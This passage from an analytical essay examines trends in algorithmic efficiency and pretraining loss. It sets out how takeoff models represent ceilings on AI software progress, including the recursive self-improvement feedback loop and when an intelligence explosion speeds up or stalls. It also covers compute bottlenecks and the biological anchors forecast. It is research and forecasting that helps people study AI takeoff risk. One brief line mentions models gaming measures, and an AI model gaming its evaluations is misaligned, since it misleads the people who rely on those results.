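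Capability kept rising even during the flat stretch. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, although their method often detects accelerations in simulated data that contain none. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

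It's harder to say what the faster fall means for efficiency. Differentiating the scaling law gives

dL/dt = −γ(L − L∞)g

where g is the continuous growth rate of effective compute. If g is constant, the loss falls more and more slowly as it nears the floor. So if the scaling law held with the same γ, a loss that falls seven times as fast from a lower level means that g rose more than sevenfold.

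But g depends on the floor, which nobody knows for this set of code. At a loss of 0.82, about the middle of the 2026 decline, and assuming γ is 0.15, effective compute was growing about 7× a year if the floor is 0.3 and about 26× if it is 0.5. Neither figure separates the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate them.

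The fall may also be a one-time catch-up, as a LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and use the extra chips it had acquired. If this is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. The loss fell by 0.23, to 0.76, in the roughly four years from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to 2026, an average of 0.06 a year.

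The measurement may also be flawed. The set of test code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the average loss per token unless someone corrects for it. Don't Worry About the Vase raises this concern but doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. A change in tokens in 2024 couldn't explain a break in 2026.

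There is better evidence about the cause of recent progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the company's acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain, with METR's estimates ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how it analyses the tests. Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His figures for training compute, discussed in the previous section, fit this claim, because if models improve while their training runs stay modest, something other than the size of the runs must be improving them.

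But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so efficiency gains may depend on growing compute even when final training runs don't grow.

### Gains that grow with the training run

Efficiency also depends on compute because the scale-dependent methods mentioned earlier save more in larger training runs. Epoch AI's 2024 study implied that language-model methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by removing known improvements from small models. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other research that those they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. Together, these amount to less than a 100-fold gain over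 11 years, or at most about 1.5× a year.

Much of the missing gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* summarises the experiments mentioned earlier, in which the Transformer's advantage grew from about 6× at 10^15 FLOP to 28× at around 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to about 91× at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer.

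The advantage grows because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the loss above the floor is k₁C^(−γ₁) for the old design and k₂C^(−γ₂) for the new one, then the compute that the old design needs to match the new one, divided by what the new one used, is proportional to

C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

When γ₂ is larger than γ₁, this ratio rises with C. In the figures above, it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If that continued while training compute grew 5× a year, the measured advantage over the LSTM would grow about 1.7× a year, even if there were no new algorithmic improvements.

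*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes another such gain. Developers had followed a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training data until the Chinchilla rule replaced it in 2022. The old rule wasted more compute the larger the model was, so correcting it is worth more at larger scales. With these scale-dependent gains included, Gundlach and colleagues could explain about 6,900-fold of the 22,000-fold improvement.

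A more recent experiment also found slow progress at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better models gave a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9× a year, which is well below the estimates for frontier models.

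Patel and Han argue that the work on models mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only at scale. Their experiment used about a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so it could hardly detect this benefit. It may also overstate how much better data helps large models, because bad text uses up capacity that a small model needs, while a large model can absorb almost everything.

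### Does the dependence on scale matter?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare efficiency growth with research effort to judge whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on a fixed stock of chips. If part of the measured growth came from larger training runs, their method overestimates how fast efficiency would grow on those chips.

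Davidson replied to this objection in November 2026. He accepts it in principle but thinks the effect is small, because of how companies probably measure progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company works out that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of 3.3×.

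To measure the new methods' gain without extra compute, the company should also use them to train a model at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the reported growth came from the larger training run.

Measuring more often reduces this bias. If training compute grows 5× a year, it grows only about 1.5× in three months, so the old and new methods are compared at nearly the same scale. An old invention such as the Transformer is part of both methods, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data needed to check.

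This is a good answer to the charge that companies credit new methods with gains that come from scale. It doesn't settle how many new methods researchers would find if scale stopped growing. Larger runs create new problems, and some ideas work only at that scale. Davidson (2026) raised this possibility himself in *Updates from METR report*, two weeks before his reply, and wrote that algorithmic progress might then be much slower. He counted METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks at Anthropic as evidence against it.

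Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made a rough correction for the effect of growing hardware on efficiency gains. Hernandez and Brown had measured a 16-month doubling time at a fixed and fairly low level of performance, while Epoch AI, using another method, had found a nine-month doubling time for image recognition. Davidson and Houlden attributed the difference to growing hardware and multiplied their estimate of the returns to research by 9/16, cutting it by almost half. If that is about right, a ceiling on compute would slow efficiency growth substantially but not stop it.

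### How far could efficiency rise?

Efficiency must have a ceiling, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a human expert. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that ceiling is by starting from the first AI that could do all of an AI company's research and asking how much more efficient its training could become. They split the distance into the gap between that AI's training and human learning, and the gap between human learning and the best possible method.

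For the first gap, they assume the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second. Thirty years are about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old's learning has taken about 10^24 FLOP. If the AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train and then gets as much research out of each operation as a human expert, its training is 10,000 times less efficient than the person's, a gap of four orders of magnitude. They widen this to a range of two to six because both numbers are uncertain.

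This is the best-supported part of the estimate, because human brains show that learning this efficient is possible. But the estimate of the brain's computing power could be wrong by a large factor, and counting only lifetime learning leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Davidson and Houlden call the 10^28 figure a toy assumption, and it now looks high. If, as Kaplan reports, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and a successor could automate AI research with 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be only two orders of magnitude, and developers would have made some of the possible efficiency gains before the AI arrived.

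The second gap is between human learning and the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden list seven sources of further gains:

| Source of gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain-sized model | 10–100,000 | Chinchilla rule applied to the brain |
| More time on relevant material | 3–10 | Hours that people spend studying |
| Better teaching material | 3–300 | Judgement |
| No biological constraints on the design | 3–100 | Judgement |
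| Best traits of different people combined | 3–10 | Rough calculation from IQ |
| Better learning algorithm | 3–30 | Judgement |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10 | Judgement |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought that some of the gains overlapped and that 14 orders of magnitude was extremely high, so they cut the upper end to 10. Adding the first gap gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

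The largest item comes from the brain's shortage of data. Davidson and Houlden treat its 10^14 or so synapses as parameters and count one data point a second, or about 10^9 in thirty years. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 2 × 10^15, two million times as many. They calculate that a model with better-balanced size and data could match the brain with four to five orders of magnitude less compute. But the rule comes from language models, and they acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different. The count of data points is also debatable, and if a second of sight and sound counted as 100, the shortage would shrink to 20,000-fold.

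The next two items concern what people learn from. A human researcher spends at most about eight hours a day on focused study, and much of their education has nothing to do with AI, so a gain of at least threefold is easy to believe. Material from an outstanding teacher is much better than the average textbook, and AI could write even better material. Nobody has measured how much compute that would save, which is why the range is as wide as 3 to 300.

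The estimate also accounts for the brain's biological limits. Signals in the brain travel slowly, synapses adjust using only local information, and the brain can't reuse the same parameters in different places as a Transformer does. Today's AI is already free of these constraints, yet by this estimate it still learns less efficiently than people. The total therefore assumes that future methods can combine the brain's strengths with AI's existing advantages.

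For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in lifetime learning adds about 30 IQ points. Combining the best traits of many people might add 100 points, equivalent to a tenfold gain. That second estimate relies on extending the IQ scale far beyond anyone who has ever taken a test. They also argue that a better learning algorithm is possible because evolution searches blindly and the human genome has room for only about 10^9 bits of instructions, while AI could write far longer ones. These points make an improvement plausible but don't show how large it would be.

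Coordination fits the list least well. Copies of an AI could share their internal states directly instead of talking, which might make a team of them more capable, but this wouldn't reduce the compute needed to train one model.

Davidson and Houlden say the estimate "involves a fair amount of guesswork" and single out the distance to the ceiling as especially uncertain. They also note that gains this large have no precedent. The biggest improvement they found in Epoch AI's data was two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2.

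The estimate also measures a different quantity from the historical rates. Studies of past progress track how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Davidson and Houlden instead estimate how far capability could rise with compute held fixed, expressed as an equivalent amount of compute. They think the room for reducing compute at fixed performance could be much smaller, because nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. The historical rates might therefore slow well before progress at fixed compute runs out.

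If the two measures did grow at the same rate, the ceiling would be years away even at the low end. The table shows how long it would take to reach after the first AI that can automate AI research, at three constant rates of efficiency growth:

| Efficiency growth per year | 6 orders of magnitude | 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 13 years | 34 years |
| 6× | 8 years | 21 years |
| 10× | 6 years | 16 years |

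A shortage of data could slow progress sooner. Better data produced most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much by filtering it. If machine-written text turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of pretraining gains would stall. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and their experiment didn't test machine-written text. Automated researchers might also speed up work on data, because it consists largely of trying different data and measuring the result.

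Efficiency data can't yet confirm or refute any of these distances to the ceiling. If efficiency followed a logistic curve and were six orders of magnitude below its ceiling, its growth rate would have fallen by only one part in a million.

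## How takeoff models represent a ceiling

The data can't yet show where algorithmic efficiency will level off, but takeoff models have to assume a limit. They depend on a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, and without a limit, the solution to the equation for that loop can reach infinity within months.

### The feedback loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, counted for example in researcher-years. Both start at 1, and they are related by

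S = I^r_s

The exponent r_s, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles when the cumulative effort I doubles. If r_s is 2, S quadruples with each doubling of I.

While people do the research, I grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, new effort arrives in proportion to S:

dI/dt = cS

Progress then depends on two opposing effects. Software gets harder to improve, because I has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r_s) to double S, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r_s) times as much new effort as the one before. But S has also just doubled, so the AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast. The length of each doubling relative to the last is therefore

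2^(1/r_s) / 2 = 2^(1/r_s − 1)

If r_s is 1, the two effects cancel and S grows exponentially. If r_s is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. If r_s is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so if the first takes a month, infinitely many fit into about nine months. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), researchers who proposed an equation of this kind treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction.

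### Adding a ceiling

One way to add a ceiling is to let r_s fall in a straight line from 1.2 to 0 as the logarithm of S approaches its limit. If x is the fraction of the logarithmic distance that software has covered, then

r_s = 1.2 × (1 − x)

This equals 1 when x is one sixth, so acceleration ends after the first sixth of the distance. Adding up the changes in doubling time gives the speed of progress at any point, relative to the start:

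speed = exp(L × [x + ln(1 − x)/1.2])

Here L is the natural logarithm of the limit, so it is 9.2 if software can improve 10,000-fold. The next table applies this to limits two, four and eight orders of magnitude away, assuming that software initially doubles once a month. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Because S never quite reaches its limit, the last two columns cover only the period until progress has slowed to a tenth of its starting speed.

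| Limit on S | Peak speed (start = 1) | Gain in S at the peak | Gain when speed has fallen to 0.1 | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | 1.07 | 2.2× | 37× | 10 |
| 10,000× | 1.15 | 4.6× | 470× | 17 |
| 100,000,000× | 1.31 | 22× | 31,000× | 27 |

Moving the limit a million times further away raises the peak speed by only 23% but makes the total gain about 800 times larger. The peaks are low because r_s starts barely above 1 and begins to fall immediately.

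The way growth slows matters as much as the height of the ceiling. Here are three rules with the same limit of 10,000 and the same starting speed of one doubling a month:

| Rule | Gain after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve | 64× | 2,900× | almost 10,000× |
| Growth rate falls with the logarithmic distance left | 28× | 240× | 2,200× |
| r_s falls in a straight line from 1.2 | 62× | 280× | 660× |

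The logistic curve grows the most because it keeps nearly its full speed until it is within a factor of ten of the ceiling. The middle rule, which produces a Gompertz curve, slows growth from the start. A forecaster who knew both the ceiling and the starting speed could therefore still be wrong by a factor of 15 after two years.

### Limits on hardware and partial automation

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy splits software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Better AI also attracts investment, which pays for more chips.

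In an example from Davidson's work, progress could start out very fast because of the number of AGI copies doing research, regardless of the ceiling. Davidson assumes that about 20,000 people were researching AI software when he wrote and that its efficiency doubled every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 researcher-years. He supposes that a doubling will take 100 times as many, or 4 million, by the time AGI arrives. If a company trains AGI with 10^32 FLOP in four months, and each copy needs 10^16 FLOP a second to run, then a tenth of the training chips can run 100 million copies. They would supply the 4 million researcher-years for a doubling in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

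Before AI can do every task, the remaining ones hold it back. Economists describe how strongly with a parameter ρ (rho), which is negative when tasks depend on each other, and Davidson uses −0.5. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation affects the economy, works the same way, and its documentation gives an example with this value. If workers are spread evenly over all tasks and AI supplies unlimited labour for a third of them, output rises only 2.25-fold. In general, if AI does a fraction a of the tasks and people stay where they are, output can rise by at most

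(1 − a)^(1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.5, the maximum increase is 4-fold when AI does 50% of the tasks and 100-fold when it does 90%. Partial automation therefore has its own ceiling, which rises as AI becomes able to do more tasks and disappears once it can do them all.

For the limit on technology, *GATE* multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency H by the share of the logarithmic distance that is left:

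growth rate of H = underlying rate × (log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

H_0 is the starting value and H_max is the ceiling. Software follows the same rule with its own ceiling. The rule is the middle one in the table above, except that the underlying rate can change with research spending.

The default ceiling for hardware is 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting value of 10^18. Epoch AI derived it with a procedure from Davidson's 2023 model. It started with Ho and colleagues' estimated limit on energy efficiency, about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, and assumed that the price of electricity falls tenfold to one cent per kilowatt-hour. This gives about 10^24 operations per dollar, which Epoch AI spread over ten years to get the annual figure.

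The distance between the starting value and the ceiling is probably overstated, because the energy limit is for 4-bit numbers while the starting value is for 16-bit arithmetic on an H100. Epoch AI's conversion to 16 bits lowers the energy limit to about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule, which would put the ceiling near 10^22, or four orders of magnitude above the start.

But an error of this size hardly matters for the next ten years. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25. Under this rule, if the underlying growth rate stayed at 1.49× a year, hardware would become 21 times more efficient in ten years with the lowest ceiling, 29 times with the default and 34 times with the highest. Without a ceiling, it would become 54 times more efficient, so removing the ceiling makes more difference than moving it by a factor of 10,000.

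*GATE* also caps total computing because chips give off heat. The cap is 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which very efficient chips could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. That is about 400 million times what the world's AI chips could do at the end of 2025, so the cap doesn't affect forecasts for the next few years.

### Software limits in Forethought's model

Neither Davidson's 2023 model nor Epoch AI's was meant to describe in detail what happens once AI does all the research, which is when a limit on software matters most. Davidson and Houlden built their model for the research group Forethought to cover that period. They keep compute fixed and start with an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They then run many simulations, drawing four inputs at random from these ranges:

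| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to software research, r_s | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The estimate of the initial speed-up comes from several rough methods. Five surveyed AI researchers gave answers that imply a speed-up of 10× when asked directly and 28× when asked about each source of gain separately. A simple economic calculation gives 15×. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI will already have made the easiest improvements.

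They built up the estimate of r_s step by step, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision:

| Adjustment | r_s afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better software makes AI smarter, not just cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Gains from work done after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger training runs to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns fall before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

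The first adjustment, which doubles r_s, determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Without it, the same steps end at about 0.6. The evidence for it consists of small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Davidson and Houlden made a separate estimate that counts only running costs and got 1 to 2, but they left out the downward adjustments in the last three rows.

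Their range for r_s gives about a 60% probability that progress speeds up after the initial jump. They assume, as in the example above, that r_s falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. They warn that this assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction", since returns might collapse early or hold up until the last factor of ten.

The model also allows for the fact that doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the pace, because they duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. The input p is the number of times the pace doubles when labour doubles, and it changes the length of each doubling relative to the last to

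2^(p × (1/r_s − 1))

| r_s | Simple rule (p = 1) | Median p (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.05 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

With the median p, an r_s of 1.2 means each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the feedback is weak. With all four inputs at their medians, the feedback raises the speed of progress by at most about a third before r_s falls below 1, so nearly all the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump.

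In 57% of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates happens within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years' worth does. Ten years' worth is much less likely because it requires both a distant limit and returns that stay high. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so a limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away allows only 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, however fast it comes. Thirty years' worth would require 30 orders of magnitude or a new kind of AI.

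They also ran a version that starts before full automation, with a median r_s of 1.7 and a limit 14 orders of magnitude away. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years' progress rose from 17% to 32%. These simulations changed both inputs at once, so they don't show how much of that increase came from the more distant limit.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

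The AI Futures Model of December 2025 lets compute change over time and divides research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better coding lets a company run more experiments until it runs short of chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, and the model assumes that a top human researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a median one. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste.

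After AI has replaced the human researchers, taste provides most of the feedback. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute produces 0.248 doublings of taste, while each doubling of software efficiency produces 0.315 doublings of the effort needed for further progress. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.79, which corresponds to r_s. If only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations.

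Progress in this model eventually levels off at the limits of intelligence, partly through a cap on taste. But the model's builders leave these limits out when they analyse whether the doublings get shorter, because the limits usually have little effect before superintelligence is reached. The shortage of chips for experiments matters more. The builders say only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

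With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. His own odds are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Takeoff could therefore take only a few years even if the feedback loop weakens over time in the median case, as long as compute keeps growing.

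### Does an S-curve mean a slow takeoff?

Software levels off in all these models, so their takeoffs are S-curves too. In Davidson's 2023 model, the intelligence explosion appears as a steep S in the plot of software progress. Most settings only affect when it starts. It disappears if the user assumes that extra researchers add almost nothing or that bottlenecks are extreme, or selects the model's conservative preset. Showing that a curve is logistic therefore doesn't show that takeoff will be slow.

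The middle of a logistic curve can be very fast. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r, where r is the initial exponential growth rate. With the same ceiling, that climb takes just over six months if the quantity initially doubles every month, and more than twelve years if it initially doubles every two years.

A takeoff with a low ceiling can be faster than one with a high ceiling. In the example with monthly doublings, if r_s starts at 3.6 and software can improve at most 100-fold, progress peaks at 5.4 times its starting speed. Software improves 98-fold in three months before progress slows to a tenth of its starting speed. If r_s starts at 1.2 and the limit is 100-million-fold, software improves only about 11-fold in three months but eventually becomes far more capable.

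A ceiling mainly limits how far takeoff can go. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord describes a more direct limit on its speed, which is the minimum time for one cycle of the feedback loop. Companies might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better pretraining run takes months and replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades.

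If each trip around the feedback loop improves AI by the same factor and takes less time than the last, growth is faster than exponential. Once the trips can't get any shorter, growth becomes a very fast exponential, which flattens into a logistic curve as AI approaches its ceiling. Someone who started measuring during the fast exponential would see an ordinary logistic curve, even though progress might be many times faster than when people did the research. Ord adds that AI that made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would still produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

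A low ceiling does slow takeoff if it lies below the milestone people care about. Suppose superintelligence takes a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute after AI automates research, but software can improve only 100-fold. In the example with r_s at 1.2, software improves 37-fold in ten months and then improves very slowly. The remaining factor of 270 has to come from more computing power, which takes about three and a half years if computing power grows 5× a year.

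### The case for a slow takeoff

A better argument for slow takeoff is that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, even far below any ceiling. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He argues that impressive gains in AI output bring sharply diminishing returns, that maintaining the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

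In the equations above, a loop that just sustains itself has an r_s of 1. If Naam's measure scales in the same way, his estimate corresponds to an r_s of 0.1 to 0.2, well below 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. With p at 0.3, each doubling would take 2.3 to 6.5 times as long as the last. Even with an eightfold speed-up at the start and an r_s of 0.2, software would double only about four times in the first year. Davidson and Houlden assume that it already doubles that often, so the initial speed-up would be gone within a year, long before software came near a limit.

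Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research is unusually easy to measure. A model's loss on text it hasn't seen shows whether pretraining has improved, and researchers could also test how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu objects that finding measures that models can't game is most of the work. Patel answers that general improvements show up on many measures at once, and that better data has mostly come from filtering text and generating more of it, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. This answer is reasonable for pretraining but weaker for research that takes judgment, since METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful.

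*Lossy self-improvement* makes a milder sceptical case, in which AI becomes central to its own development but adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste, so progress ends up "more linear than exponential". Such waste lowers p in the equations. Davidson and Houlden's median of 0.3 already assumes a lot of waste, but they know of no good evidence for the part that reflects duplicated work.

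Whether progress is linear also depends on what we measure. In the feedback equation, S grows linearly if r_s is 0.5. But the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly while compute grew exponentially, so a linear rise in the index would be consistent with an r_s of 1.

#### Running out of compute

The most serious objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, millions of AI researchers have to share them. Davidson and Houlden combine labour and compute in a formula that sets ρ to 0, so more labour always speeds up research, though with diminishing returns. A negative ρ puts a hard limit on the speed-up. The table shows how much faster research gets on fixed chips if labour and compute start out equally important:

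| ρ | With 900 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30× | No limit |
| −0.155 | 13× | 88× |
| −0.5 | 3.7× | 4× |
| −1 | 2× | 2× |

Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AI copies, each working 30 times as fast, replace each researcher, which multiplies labour by 900. Their speed-up is 15×, rather than the 30× in the top row, because they also allow for duplicated work. The AI Futures Model uses a median substitution parameter of −0.155 between coding labour and experiment compute. With the −0.5 that Davidson's 2023 model uses for bottlenecks between tasks, even unlimited labour would make research only four times as fast.

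Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments less compute-intensive, so the same chips can run more of them as software improves. The limits in the table would then rise over time. The AI Futures Model's developers add that a company with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Researchers consulted for the AI 2027 scenario estimated that they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. That suggests a fairly mild bottleneck, but it's a guess about a tenfold change, and full automation would change the ratio of labour to compute far more.

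How much a fixed supply of chips limits progress depends on which experiments matter. If small ones are enough, reducing the compute each one needs mostly removes this limit. But Davidson and Houlden think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. With a fixed number of chips, a company can run only a few of these at a time, and better algorithms help only if researchers use them to run these experiments with less compute instead of training stronger models.

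#### Waiting for training

Training each new generation of AI could also take months, however quickly the researchers think. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If software previously had to double five times before the pace doubled, it would now have to double six times. This hardly changed their results, and the chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at just under 60%.

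But these models assume that training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts. A minimum training time might still allow a very fast takeoff. If each generation improved effective compute tenfold and took at least a month to train, AI could progress as much in one year as it would in twelve years at recent rates. If the minimum were six months, it could make only two years' worth of progress in a year.

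#### Evidence of acceleration

In September 2026, Naam saw no signs that progress was accelerating. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, as Salvaggio recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This weakens Naam's argument, but we can't infer r_s on fixed hardware from it, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4× a year. To estimate r_s, a company would have to hold one research team's compute constant, give the team more AI labour and measure how much faster its software improved.

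## How ceilings on inputs move timelines

Takeoff models measure takeoff from the point when AI can automate its own research. How soon that happens depends on how fast effective compute grows.

Suppose the necessary system takes 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best one, or three more orders of magnitude. If compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, and the system arrives in about 2.8 years (3/1.08). If efficiency keeps growing 3× a year but compute growth drops to 1.5×, roughly what better chips alone would provide, the system arrives in 4.6 years. If compute stops growing and efficiency continues at the same rate, it arrives in 6.3 years.

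These delays assume that efficiency keeps tripling every year, but researchers need chips for their experiments. If efficiency growth slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the system would take 9.5 years to arrive when compute growth dropped to 1.5× a year. If both inputs levelled off before their product had grown 1,000-fold, the system would never arrive.

A slowdown causes less delay if it comes late. If compute growth drops only after two years, effective compute has already grown by 2.2 of the three orders of magnitude, and the system arrives after 3.3 years instead of 4.6.

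### Near and distant ceilings

Growth can also slow gradually towards a ceiling. The next table shows how many years effective compute takes to grow 1,000-fold if it initially grows 12× a year and follows either a logistic or a Gompertz curve. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the ceiling divided by the current level.

| Ceiling, as a multiple of the threshold | Logistic | Gompertz |
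|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| 1.1 | 3.7 | 12.1 |
| 0.9 | Never | Never |

On a logistic curve, a ceiling ten times above the threshold delays the system by about two weeks. Only a ceiling within about a factor of two of the threshold delays it much. Delays are longer on a Gompertz curve because it slows from the start, but a ceiling 1,000 times above the threshold still delays the system by only about a year.

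Nobody knows the threshold precisely. Davidson puts the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI at one to eight orders of magnitude. At growth of 12× a year, one order of magnitude takes 11 months and eight take more than seven years. Unless the ceiling is close to the threshold, that uncertainty affects the timeline more than the choice between the two curves does.

Forecasters change their thresholds. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by six months. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly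 because he also now expected faster doublings. By August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast built on this kind of arithmetic is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" for Open Philanthropy. It estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, calculated the compute needed to train a neural network that does as much, and adjusted for better algorithms.

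We can't tell from the brain how much training an AI needs, so Cotra averaged several estimates, called anchors. Some differed in how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. The largest was all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution.

Cotra let each input level off. Spending on a training run could rise to 1% of the largest economy's output, price-performance could improve by about six orders of magnitude, and algorithms could improve by a few orders of magnitude. The median date was around 2050.

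Alexander looks back at the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, using a 2025 comparison by John Crox of the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's data:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the error. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out. Over six years, effective compute would grow about 2,200-fold at the assumed rate and 1.5-million-fold at the actual one.

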